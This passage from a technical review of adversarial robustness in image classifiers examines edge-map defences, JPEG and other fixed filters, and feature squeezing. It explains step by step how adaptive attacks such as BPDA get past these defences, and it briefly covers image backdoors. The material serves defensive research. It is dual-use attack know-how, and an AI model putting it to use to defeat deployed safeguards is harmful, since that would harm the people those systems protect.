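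The failure of AugMix is a warning that random variety can do harm, but the experiment was rather unfavourable to it. The networks had only four layers, the images were 32 pixels wide, and the researchers replaced the consistency term with an ordinary loss on the mixed images. The winning method also benefited from a generator built to imitate the kind of damage in the test.

Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, measured how much such an overlap contributes. Their classifier inspects products for missing or wrongly combined parts. They tested it on clean images and on an altered set, with some images darkened and others zoomed out. They report AUROC, the probability that a faulty product receives a higher anomaly score than a sound one. With darkened and zoomed-out images in training, the classifier scored 94.9% on clean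 images and 94.1% on the altered set. Without them, it scored 93.2% and 92.5%.

Withholding the overlapping augmentations lowered scores by about 1.6 points on both sets, and the alterations lowered scores by less than one point with or without those augmentations. Two leading detectors that compare each product with stored normal images fell from 97.7% to 68.1% and from 96.4% to 62.3%. Efe and Temizel attribute their classifier's stability to training on sound and faulty products under the same conditions. The classifier also started from DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model, which may have contributed.

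## Classifying from edge maps

The recipes in the previous section vary texture and colour so that a network relies on them less. A more drastic method removes both by using an edge detector to turn each photograph into a line drawing. The classifier receives only the drawing, in training and at test time. This defence relies on outlines surviving changes to the photograph that are too small to notice. Outlines largely survive in simple pictures, such as clothes on a plain background, but on ordinary photographs an attacker can add and remove enough edges to fool the classifier on most images.

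### Texture and shape

The idea of classifying from edge maps rests on a comparison between networks and people. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks sorted the images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The networks also did much worse than people on line drawings from an edge detector, but they had not been trained on such drawings.

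This preference depends on the training images. A ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time when trained on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph was repainted in the style of a random painting.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the interpretation. They note that the transferred texture often includes pieces of contour and covers the background as well as the object, and that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline. In their own test, they removed one kind of information at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after a smoothing filter suppressed texture. When they destroyed local shape by cutting each image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. These results suggest that ordinary networks already depend heavily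 on contours, but mostly on short ones. A ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% after the same shuffling, so this dependence also varies with training.

Resistance to small perturbations doesn't seem to require a human-like preference for shape. Adversarial training protects against such perturbations, but *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) found that an adversarially trained network's shape preference was well below the human range.

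### The Sobel and Canny filters

The Sobel filter measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel. For changes from left to right, it takes the 3 × 3 block of values around the pixel, multiplies them by the weights below and adds up the results:

(−1, 0, +1)

(−2, 0, +2)

(−1, 0, +1).

The total, Gx, is zero where the brightness is even. At a vertical boundary between brightness 0.2 on the left and 0.6 on the right, it is 4 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.2 = 1.6. The same weights turned by 90° give Gy, which measures changes from top to bottom. The strength of the edge is

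G = √(Gx² + Gy²),

and the ratio of Gy to Gx gives its direction.

The Canny detector turns these measurements into thin white lines on black in five steps.

- It blurs the image with a Gaussian filter of width σ to reduce noise.
- It applies the Sobel filter to find the strength and direction of the edge at every pixel.
- It compares each pixel with its neighbours on either side of the edge and sets it to zero unless it is the strongest. This thins the lines.
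- It sorts the remaining pixels with two thresholds. Those above the upper one are strong, those between the two are weak, and it discards the rest.
- It keeps every strong pixel, and any weak pixel that connects to a strong one.

The finished map contains only zeros and ones, so a slight change in brightness often leaves it unchanged, and the defence relies on this.

### How far a small change can move an edge

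Ignoring their signs, the Sobel weights add up to 8. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can therefore shift Gx by up to

8 × 8/255 = 64/255 ≈ 0.25.

To do this, the attacker brightens every pixel whose weight is positive and darkens every pixel whose weight is negative, as in the attack on the toy classifier. The attacker can make the same change along the whole length of a line. Darkening one side by 8 brightness steps and brightening the other by 8 creates an edge 16 steps high, or cancels an existing edge of that height.

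Suppose the detector keeps responses above 100/255. A boundary with a difference of 30 brightness steps has a response of 120/255. The attacker can lower this to 56/255, and the line disappears. A difference of 15 steps has a response of 60/255, which the attacker can raise to 124/255 to produce a line. The attacker can move any response between 36/255 and 164/255 to either side of the threshold. A boundary between pure black and pure white has a response of 1,020/255, far above this range, so the attacker's budget is enough to add or erase faint edges but not to erase bold outlines.

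The blur in Canny's first step doesn't change this much. With σ = 1, it reduces the attacker's largest shift from 64/255 to about 41/255, but it weakens a sharp, straight edge by the same proportion. The developer can keep the same thresholds and lose some real edges, or lower them and detect the attacker's edges again. Canny's last step can also increase the damage, because removing one strong pixel may remove a chain of weak pixels that depended on it.

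The 3 × 3 blocks overlap, so a change that helps the attacker at one pixel may hurt at the next. The attacker also has to find out which edges matter to the classifier. An ordinary gradient attack gets no information through Canny's thresholds because their gradient is zero almost everywhere, so Canny masks gradients whether or not its edges are stable.

### EdgeNetRob and Robust Canny

*Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested edge maps against attackers who know about the edge detector. The EdgeNetRob system extracts an edge map from every image and trains an ordinary classifier on the maps. To attack the detector and classifier together with PGD, the researchers replaced the Canny detector's thresholds with smooth approximations when computing gradients (BPDA).

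Ordinary Canny did poorly in this test, so the researchers developed Robust Canny, which sets every edge strength below a level α to zero straight after the Sobel filter. This removes faint responses that the attacker has created in flat areas before the later steps can turn them into lines. They also found that a stronger blur and higher thresholds made the edges more stable but lowered clean accuracy.

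The table gives percent accuracy at a budget of 25/255 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. RCF is a neural network trained to trace outlines.

| Edge detector | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCF | 90.2 | 50.1 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Canny | 88.3 | 67.0 | 54.1 | 40.0 |
| Robust Canny | 87.0 | 79.0 | 78.5 | 76.8 |

With RCF, the classifier kept 0.18% accuracy. Robust Canny nearly doubled the accuracy of ordinary Canny under the strongest attack but lowered accuracy on clean images by about one percentage point.

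RCF's failure agrees with earlier work on HED, another neural edge detector. In *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection*, Cosgrove and Yuille (2019) lowered HED's F-score from 0.775 to 0.312 by changing each pixel by up to 16 brightness steps, and to 0.445 with changes of up to 4 steps. The F-score combines the share of real edges found with the share of reported edges that are real. The attacks could hide the line between a mountain and the sky, which takes some context to find, but usually failed on obvious edges such as an animal's high-contrast leg.

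These perturbations also misled image classifiers, although the attack had used only the edge detector. One version reduced the ImageNet accuracy of VGG16 from 71.3% to 14.3%. VGG16 is an easy target because HED shares its design and starts from its weights, but the accuracy of ResNet-152 fell too, by 34 points. Shuffling the pixels of the perturbation removed the effect, so the effect depended on the pattern and not just the amount of noise. A learned edge detector can therefore introduce the same weakness it was meant to remove.

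### Photographs with less distinct outlines

The next table, also in percent, compares EdgeNetRob with adversarial training. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. For ImageNet, the comparison uses a faster form of adversarial training.

| Dataset and budget | Method | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 25/255 | Adversarial training | 87.0 | 74.8 | 72.6 |
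| Fashion-MNIST, 25/255 | EdgeNetRob | 87.0 | 78.5 | 76.8 |
| CelebA, 8/255 | Adversarial training | 92.8 | 82.6 | 81.3 |
| CelebA, 8/255 | EdgeNetRob | 94.5 | 84.4 | 82.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training | 76.5 | 45.8 | 44.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | EdgeNetRob | 79.2 | 45.3 | 33.1 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarial training | 55.5 | 30.5 | 30.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | EdgeNetRob | 64.1 | 31.2 | 22.7 |

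On clothing and faces, EdgeNetRob did slightly better than adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the two were about level after 10 attack steps, but EdgeNetRob was well behind after 40. Between 10 and 40 steps, it lost 12 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, while the adversarially trained networks lost less than 2. EdgeNetRob's accuracy was falling fast enough that more steps would probably lower it further, so the 40-step figures likely overstate its robustness on these two datasets. An attack with hundreds of steps and several random starts would give a better estimate.

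Sun and colleagues also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the system with small random changes to the input. EdgeNetRob did better than adversarial training under this attack, and they take the result as support for their main test. The support is weak because small random changes may not alter the edge map, which would leave SPSA with little information for estimating gradients.

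The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet systems don't rely on edges alone, either. With Robust Canny as the only input, the CIFAR-10 classifier scored 67.9% on clean images and 36.3% under the 40-step attack, below adversarial training on both measures. To recover clean accuracy, the researchers added the output of a small three-layer network that learns its own edge features. Used alone, those features gave 87.1% accuracy on clean images and 0.8% under attack. Compared with Robust Canny alone, the combination in the table scored 11 points higher on clean images and 3 points lower under attack.

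Another version, EdgeGANRob, uses a generative network to colour in the edge map before classification. The researchers first trained this network to produce realistic pictures from edges, then trained it together with the classifier. On CelebA, EdgeGANRob scored 95.9% on clean images and 84.6% under the 40-step attack. Both figures are higher than those for adversarial training and EdgeNetRob, though an undefended network scored 98.3% on clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, EdgeGANRob did worse than EdgeNetRob on both clean and attacked images. A generator given only the edges can produce a plausible texture but can't recover the real one, and in varied photographs the real texture often helps to identify the object.

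### Attacks through a substitute edge detector

Borji (2020), in *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, reports much higher scores for a network that receives both the image and its Canny edge map, added as an extra channel. The network trains on adversarially perturbed versions of this combined input. Before each classification, the system replaces the edge channel with a new one computed from the image.

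On CIFAR-10, this recomputation raised accuracy from 15.5% to 66.1% against a 40-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. Adversarial training on photographs alone gave 45.0%. But the attack changed the edge channel directly, as if it were another set of input pixels, and the system then discarded those changes. The 66.1% therefore measures robustness against an attacker who doesn't know about the recomputation.

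In an MNIST test of a version with faster adversarial training and a budget of 0.3, or about 77 brightness steps, accuracy under attack was 0% before the system recomputed the edges and 98.6% afterwards, the same as on clean images. Such a large perturbation would normally cause at least a few extra errors, so their absence suggests that the attack relied on changing the channel that the system discarded.

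Borji considered attackers who know that the system uses edges. One test replaced Canny with HED, and another, on MNIST, replaced it with a network trained to imitate Canny. Each substitute had its own classifier, and gradient attacks easily fooled both systems. When Borji passed the same attacked images through the real Canny detector and a classifier trained on its edge maps, the classifier still got most of them right. Borji attributes this to Canny's all-or-nothing output.

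Both tests are transfer attacks, which are weaker than an attack on the real system. An attacker with full knowledge would run the real detector and classifier at every step to check whether each change had worked, and use the substitute only to compute gradients. Sun and colleagues reduced ordinary Canny to 40.0% on Fashion-MNIST this way. Borji's results show that perturbations made for one edge detector don't readily carry over to another, but they don't show that Canny's own edges are hard to change.

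Borji also argues that a successful attack would have to visibly damage the image's structure. This is plausible for bold outlines, but the Sobel calculation is evidence against it for faint edges, since a difference of 16 brightness steps is easy to miss in a busy photograph.

### An edge branch beside an ordinary network

*Edge Detectors Can Make Deep Convolutional Neural Networks More Robust* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original network and adds a second path for edges. This path uses small filters with the Sobel pattern of positive, zero and negative weights in four directions, but learns the size of each weight. A threshold layer then outputs 1 wherever the response reaches a set fraction of the strongest response in its channel, and 0 elsewhere. The final layers receive these binary features together with those from the original network.

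Since the threshold blocks gradients, the researchers compared three ways an attack could get past it. They used FGSM on CIFAR-10 against VGG16 with the edge branch.

- The attack can treat the threshold as if it passed the gradient straight through, as the training procedure does. Accuracy was 64.2%.
- It can use the slope of a smooth curve in place of the threshold. Accuracy was 44.9%.
- It can pass no gradient through the threshold at all. Accuracy was 44.4%.

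The wrong choice of gradient would have made the defence look 20 points stronger than it was. Ding and colleagues used the zero gradient in their other tests. It usually gave the strongest attack of the three, but it limits the attack to the parts of the network outside the edge branch.

Against an eight-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, the branch raised VGG16's accuracy from 1.9% to 8.1% and ResNet-34's from 0.5% to 1.0%. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point for VGG16 and by nearly 5 points for ResNet-34. The researchers call the method "effective but not that significant".

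Their pictures help to explain the small gain. At a budget of 16/255, ResNet-34 misclassified several images whose binary edge features had changed little or not at all. Disturbing the ordinary features was enough, so the attacker didn't need to move any edges. Any system that gives a classifier both the photograph and its edges, including Shape Defense, could have this weakness. Giving the classifier only the edges avoids the problem but lowers clean accuracy.

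### Common corruptions

Edge maps might be more useful against corruptions such as fog or sensor noise than against adversarial attacks, because corruptions aren't designed to exploit a classifier's weak points. The evidence is mixed. Sun and colleagues found that EdgeNetRob raised average accuracy over the 15 corruption types used in ImageNet-C from 65.0% to 68.3% on CelebA, from 67.2% to 71.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 25.1% on ImageNet. It made little difference on Fashion-MNIST and lowered accuracy from 27.4% to 22.6% on Tiny ImageNet.

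Sun and colleagues deliberately did not compare EdgeNetRob with augmentation methods. Its error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was about 28%, compared with 12.5% for AugMix, and the differences between the networks are too small to explain that gap. On ImageNet, EdgeNetRob lost 12 points of accuracy on clean images and gained less than 2 on corrupted ones.

*Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam et al., 2021) tests whether a stronger preference for shape protects a network that still receives photographs. The paper compares ResNet-18 networks trained on 20 ImageNet classes. All except the standard network learned first from one kind of altered image, then from a mixture of those images and ordinary photographs. Every network reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs. The table shows how many of 100 images with conflicting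 shape and texture each network classified by shape, and its average accuracy on corrupted photographs.

| Images used in the first stage | Classified by shape | Accuracy on corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 64.7 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 71.8 |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly reduced accuracy on corrupted images. The most robust network, trained on the blended images, had only a modest preference for shape. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from the variety of styles, which acts as strong augmentation, and that the preference for shape is a by-product. This agrees with the results for AugMix, which also blends varied images with the original.

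They also found that an ordinary network already has many of the features it needs. Each normalisation layer rescales the network's internal values with a few adjustable numbers. When they tuned only these numbers on blurred images, accuracy on blur rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. Tuning on the test corruption isn't a practical defence, but the result suggests that standard training produces robust features and gives them too little weight.

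More recent work uses edges to guide training and leaves the input unchanged. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, trained a ResNet-34 on Canny maps of ImageNet and reached 55.8% accuracy, compared with 73.9% for the same design trained on photographs. They then trained a new network on photographs to match both the correct labels and the edge network's predictions, a method called distillation. It scored 71.2% on photographs and 27.9% on sketches, where the standard network scored 23.7%. It was also more robust to shifted colours.

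Fine-grained noise had the opposite effect. The distilled network lost 35.5 points and the standard network lost 29.6. This may be because edge detection depends on differences between neighbouring pixels, which fine noise disturbs.

A network trained on recordings from event cameras, sensors that register only changes in brightness, gave better results. A network distilled from it lost about 12 points to the same noise and did equally well on sketches. Under adversarial attack, the distilled network usually did better than the standard network at budgets up to 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Kihara and colleagues tested no larger budgets, and the advantage disappeared when they trained both networks longer and with stronger augmentation.

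### Where edge maps work best

Edge maps work best as a defence when the picture is simple and has a clear outline. A shoe against a black background has edges far above any reasonable threshold, and the flat areas around it produce only faint responses, which Robust Canny can remove. The outline alone is often enough to tell a shoe from a shirt. On Fashion-MNIST, whose images are like this, EdgeNetRob matched adversarial training on clean images and beat it by about 4 points under the strongest attack. It also needs less computation, because training doesn't include an attack on every batch.

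Edge maps can also remove some backdoors. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small mark to some training images and changes their labels, so that the trained network gives a chosen answer whenever it sees the mark. In tests by Sun and colleagues, a planted mark produced the chosen answer 99.5% of the time with an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 9.4% of the time with EdgeNetRob. The protection was weaker on Tiny ImageNet, where one kind of mark still worked 55.5% of the time.

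*Edge-Based Learning for Improved Classification Under Adversarial Noise* (Kansana, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared networks trained on brain scans and chest X-rays with networks trained on Canny edge maps of the same scans, using six network designs. Under attack, the edge-trained network was more accurate in 11 of the 12 comparisons. For a small network on brain scans, accuracy fell from 97% to 56% with ordinary images and from 95% to 86% with edge maps.

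The attack was a single FGSM step with a budget of 0.015 for the brain scans, or about 4 brightness levels. The researchers apparently added it to the finished edge maps. A change of that size can't turn a white pixel black, and thresholding the map again would erase it. A real attacker would alter the scan before edge detection. Kansana and colleagues' pictures suggest this would be more damaging. With a budget of 0.04, noise that was barely visible in a brain scan became obvious once they applied the Canny filter.

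## JPEG compression, smoothing and other fixed filters

Mild filters, such as JPEG compression or a slight blur, leave the picture recognisable, so a developer can put one in front of an existing classifier in the hope of removing adversarial perturbations. This often works when the attacker computed the perturbation without the filter. Attackers who include the filter in their calculations have defeated nearly every filter tested this way.

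### Four filters

*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2018) tested four such filters on ImageNet photographs, along with averaging over random crops.

- Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel value to one of a few evenly spaced levels. Guo and colleagues kept 3 bits per value, which gives 8 levels instead of 256.
- JPEG compression cuts the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from broad to fine. It divides the strength of each wave by a fixed number and rounds the result to a whole number. The divisors are generally larger for fine waves, so weak fine detail usually rounds to zero. The experiments used quality 75 out of 100.
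- Total variation minimisation drops about half of the pixels at random and looks for the simplest image z that fits the rest. It minimises the difference between z and the input on the remaining pixels, plus λ · TV(z), where TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and λ is 0.03. Flattening a faint ripple lowers TV(z) and hardly affects the fit, so ripples disappear. Flattening a strong edge would spoil the fit, so the edge stays.
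- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from pieces of clean photographs, each 5 × 5 pixels. For each part of the input, the program searches a million pieces for the most similar ones, picks one and hides the seams. The finished picture contains none of the attacker's pixels, but the attacker's changes still influence which pieces the program picks.

### Rounding to eight grey levels

Bit-depth reduction can erase a small change to a pixel or enlarge it. With 8 levels, the gap between neighbouring levels is 255/7, or about 36 brightness steps, and the rounding thresholds lie halfway between levels. If an attacker raises a pixel value from 40 to 48, it rounds to 36 both before and after, so the filter erases the change. If the attacker raises a value from 50 to 58, it rounds to 36 before and 73 after, so the filter enlarges the change from 8 to more than 36.

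There are seven thresholds. If pixel values are spread evenly over the range, 7 × 16/255, or about 44% of them, lie within 8 steps of a threshold, and the attacker can move these to a different level. For half of them, about 22% of all values, the threshold lies above. Raising every value by 8 therefore leaves 78% of the filtered values unchanged and raises the other 22% by a full level. The average change is

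0.22 × 36.4 ≈ 8,

exactly what it would be without the filter.

For the toy classifier from the first section, a crafted perturbation of 8/255 therefore still shifts the total by about 96 on average after rounding to eight levels, with a standard deviation of about 3. Rounding also roughly preserves the average shift from a smaller perturbation. If the attacker moves each value by one brightness step, the filter erases over 97% of the changes but enlarges each of the others to 36 steps.

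Deep networks are less regular than the toy classifier, and rounding also disturbs the image itself. The rounding error has a standard deviation of 36.4/√12, or about 10.5 brightness steps, which is more than the attacker's 8. A perturbation that only just pushed the image into the wrong class may fail after rounding. This could explain why rounding stops many attacks that weren't designed to get past it, and why it lowers accuracy on clean images.

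JPEG compression represents an image as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each one. In most photographs, the fine waves are weak enough to fall well inside the range that rounds to zero, so JPEG erases small changes to them fairly reliably. The broad waves vary more in strength and JPEG rounds them in finer steps, so an attacker's changes to them are more likely to survive.

### Results against attackers who ignored the filter

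Guo and colleagues used four attacks: FGSM, a ten-step version of FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. The last two search for perturbations with a small ℓ2 norm. The researchers did not adapt any of the attacks to the filter.

The first experiments placed each filter in front of an ordinary ResNet-50, which classified 76% of clean images correctly, and the attacks targeted that network. Without a filter, the attacks nearly always succeeded. With total variation minimisation or quilting, the network classified 30% to 40% of the attacked images correctly, although quilting severely reduced accuracy on clean images.

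Retraining the network on filtered images helped much more. It adapted the network to the filter's output, but the attacks were still computed against the original network, so they no longer targeted the one being tested. The researchers therefore attacked the retrained networks too. The table gives accuracy in percent for perturbations whose ℓ2 norm was about 6% of the image's.

| Attack | Quilting, original network attacked | Quilting, retrained network attacked | Total variation, retrained network attacked | Ensemble adversarial training |
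|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 69.7 | 66.3 | 80.3 |
| FGSM | 65.5 | 39.6 | 31.4 | 69.2 |
| FGSM, ten steps | 65.6 | 33.2 | 41.0 | 5.1 |
| DeepFool | 65.2 | 34.5 | 44.7 | 1.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 64.1 | 30.5 | 48.4 | 22.2 |

Quilting lost about half its accuracy under the ten-step attack once the attacker had the weights of the network in use, even though the attacker still ignored the filter. JPEG and bit-depth reduction were already weak defences at this stage.

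The last column shows a larger network trained on one-step perturbations computed against itself and one other network. It did much worse than the filters under three of the four attacks, but the comparison favours the filters, as Guo and colleagues acknowledged. The attacks on the adversarially trained network used the gradient of the whole system, while the attacks on the filtered networks used a gradient that left out the filter.

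Guo et al. expected total variation minimisation and quilting to also resist attackers who knew about the defence, because both methods are random and hard to differentiate. They left attacks designed around the filters to future work, and other researchers published such attacks the same year.

### Gradient masking

Like Canny's thresholds, a rounding filter has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls this a shattered gradient and describes two other ways a defence's design can mask gradients. A randomised defence gives a different gradient on every run, and a very long chain of calculations can make the gradient shrink to almost zero or grow extremely large.

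Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a defence is masking its gradients.

- A one-step attack does more damage than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without gradients does more damage than a white-box attack.
- Random search within the budget finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
- Raising the budget hardly lowers accuracy, or some images survive an unlimited budget. With no limit, accuracy should fall to zero.

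The table contains one possible example. With total variation minimisation, accuracy was 31.4% after one step of FGSM and 41.0% after ten. This result is ambiguous because the attacks did not account for the filter, which may disrupt a finely tuned perturbation more than a crude one.

### How BPDA gets round a filter

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) recovers a usable gradient. For a filter g, a classifier f and the current attacked image x, each round of the attack has three steps.

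- The attacker passes x through the real filter and gets g(x).
- The attacker runs the classifier on g(x) and computes the gradient of the loss at that filtered image.
- The attacker changes x in the direction of this gradient and brings it back within the budget.

In symbols, the attack uses

∇ₓL(f(g(x))) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z)) at z = g(x).

The attack treats the filter as if it returned its input unchanged, but only when computing the gradient. This approximation is reasonable because these filters are meant to return nearly the same picture. It works even for coarse rounding, as in the eight-level example, because the output is flat within each step but rises on average as fast as the input. Each gradient is inexact, so the attack may need more rounds, and Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000.

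The attack has to use the real filter in the forward calculation. When Athalye and colleagues used a substitute there as well, the attack became much weaker or failed. Borji's tests with substitute edge detectors had the same drawback.

BPDA alone defeated JPEG and bit-depth reduction. For total variation minimisation and quilting, Athalye and colleagues also averaged the gradient over random draws. Accuracy with the strongest of these defences fell to 0% at a perturbation strength of 1%, a sixth of that in the table. The attack also made the system return a wrong class chosen in advance for every image.

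Athalye and colleagues note that quilting may resist attacks better if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works. But relying on a secret design violates the cryptographic principle that Guo and colleagues themselves endorse.

Thermometer encoding, another input filter, did little better on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. To attack it, BPDA replaces the sharp jumps from 0 to 1 with gradual slopes when computing gradients. This reduced accuracy from the reported 50% to 0% without adversarial training, and from the reported 80% to 30% with it. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding did harm, because the network had trained against an attack that was too weak.

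PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one. Its reported accuracy of 46% fell to 9%, and adding it to an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust.

### The filter and the classifier as one system

The failure of these filters follows from a general argument. A filter followed by a classifier is itself a classifier,

h(x) = f(g(x)),

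with its own decision boundary and its own errors. If perturbations computed against f fail against h, this shows that the two systems make different errors. It doesn't show that h has no errors nearby.

For h to be safe at an image x, f must correctly classify the filtered image g(x + δ) for every perturbation δ within the budget, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The size of this set of filtered images depends on the filter and on x.

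In a black-and-white scan with values near 0 or 255, a filter that rounds every value to pure black or white erases any change of 8, so the attacker can produce only one filtered picture. When a filter with eight levels is applied to a varied CIFAR-10 photograph, about 1,350 of the 3,072 values lie close enough to a threshold to switch levels. The attacker can then produce about 2^1,350 different filtered pictures, and f must classify all of them correctly.

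Smoothing has a different weakness, which is that it preserves broad changes to the image. A blur replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of its neighbours. If the attacker raises some values by 8 and lowers others by 8 in a fine chequerboard, the blur nearly cancels the pattern. If the attacker raises every value in a broad area by 8, the average also rises by 8, so the blur doesn't remove the change. Nor does a median filter, which replaces each value with the middle one of its neighbourhood. An attacker who knows about the smoothing therefore has reason to use broad patterns, which Yin and colleagues found can also fool networks.

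A more precise filter does not necessarily make a classifier more robust. Defense-GAN replaces each input with the nearest picture that a generative model can produce, in the hope that no such picture is adversarial. On MNIST, Athalye and colleagues found adversarial pictures among the model's own outputs, close to real digits. A perfect version of the filter would return these unchanged. The real filter is less precise, and because of its imprecision an attack on the whole system succeeded on only 45% of images.

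Filters can still help when the attacker can't respond to them and the task doesn't depend on fine detail. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on agents that control simulated robots from camera images. JPEG compression and median filtering recovered part of the performance lost to attacks that ignored the filter, but less when the attacker allowed for it.

The benefit also varied by task, and was largest for sliding a plate and smallest for balancing a pole on a cart. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the plate and its goal stay recognisable after filtering, while smoothing can blur the thin pole that the agent needs to see.

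### Tests from 2026

In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked models that receive a screenshot and an instruction and return the position of a mouse click. With a budget of 16/255, their attack moved the click off the correct element in 75.1% of cases for one model and 72.9% for another. Fixed JPEG compression or Gaussian blur cut these rates to between 13% and 21%, but also lowered accuracy on clean screenshots by up to 5 percentage points. Ran and Zhao did not optimise the attack against the filters, so their results don't show how well the filters would work against an attacker who knew about them.

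In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of attack on a system in which a small network on a device classifies an image when its confidence is high and otherwise sends the image to a larger network in the cloud. The attack lowers the small network's confidence to overload the cloud service. With a budget of 8/255, it raised the share of 1,000 CIFAR-100 images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%.

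The researchers tried twelve settings of JPEG, bit-depth reduction, median filtering, added noise, random resizing, and a combination of rounding and median filtering. When the attack was computed without the filter, the best setting, JPEG at quality 50, lowered the share of images sent to the cloud to 85.6%. When the attack included the filter, using BPDA or averaging over random draws, the share rose to at least 99.8% for every setting. The filters lowered the small network's accuracy on clean images by up to 6.1 percentage points, and none raised it.

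This test measured confidence rather than counting wrong labels, and its bit-depth settings kept 32 or more levels, a milder reduction than the 8 levels Guo and colleagues used. It is still the most direct recent evidence on fixed filters because it compares both kinds of attacker on the same images.

Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, tested whether the benefit of filtering depends on the network. They took 500 Tiny ImageNet images that all three of their networks classified correctly, attacked them with FGSM, and then applied six filters. The attack budget was 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, nominally about an eighth of a brightness step. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that each network classified correctly after filtering.

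| Filter | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction, 16 levels | 52.2 | 16.3 | 0.2 |
| Gaussian blur, then JPEG | 31.2 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 22.1 | 18.3 | 0.6 |
| Median filter, 5 × 5 | 22.1 | 13.2 | 0.0 |

Mukta and colleagues conclude that filters fail on MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 because both use depthwise-separable convolutions, a design common on phones and cameras that processes each channel separately before combining them. The evidence for this is thin because the study used only three networks and one weak attack, which did not take the filters into account.

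The results for EfficientNetB0 are also anomalous. The standard measure of how closely an attacked image matches the original should fall as the budget grows, but it had the same very low value at every budget. Mukta and colleagues attribute this to the way the network scales its input and exclude the network from their comparison of image quality, but they keep its accuracy figures. A scaling mismatch could also explain why the attack succeeded on every image at the smallest budget and why no filter helped, so the last column may be weak evidence about the network's design.

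The ResNet50 results are easier to interpret. Even against a weak attack that did not account for the filter, the best setting recovered only about half of the images.

### Using a filter to detect attacks

Feature squeezing, a method by Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi, uses filters to detect attacks instead of removing them. The system classifies each image twice, once as it arrived and once after filtering, and compares the two lists of class probabilities:

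d(x) = ‖p(x) − p(g(x))‖₁,

where the norm adds up the absolute differences. If d(x) exceeds a threshold chosen on clean images, the system rejects the input. Suppose there are two classes. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10 before filtering and 0.85 and 0.15 afterwards, d(x) is 0.1. If they change to 0.20 and 0.80, d(x) is 1.4, and the system would probably reject the image.

The method assumes that filtering changes the classifier's prediction much more for an attacked image than for a clean one. This can hold when the perturbation is fragile, even if the filter doesn't restore the correct prediction.

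An attacker who knows the rule has to find a perturbation that produces a wrong answer and also keeps d(x) below the threshold, so that both versions of the image receive the same wrong answer. The attacker can use BPDA to get a gradient through the filter. Fooling both the detector and the classifier is harder than fooling the classifier alone, but the attacker can still target them together as one system.

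Combining several filters doesn't remove their vulnerability to adaptive attacks. A 2017 study by He, Wei and colleagues found that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest part. In that study, an adaptive attacker evaded feature squeezing with small perturbations.

Mukta and colleagues recommend feature squeezing for the networks on which filters failed to restore the correct answer, but their data don't support this well. On EfficientNetB0, a 5 × 5 median filter caused errors on 44.8% of clean images and corrected none of the attacked ones. If the filter left the answers for attacked images mostly unchanged, as the researchers say, then rejecting images whose answers change after filtering would mainly reject clean ones. The researchers didn't test a working detector, and they acknowledge that an informed attacker could evade one.

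### AI agents that attack published defences

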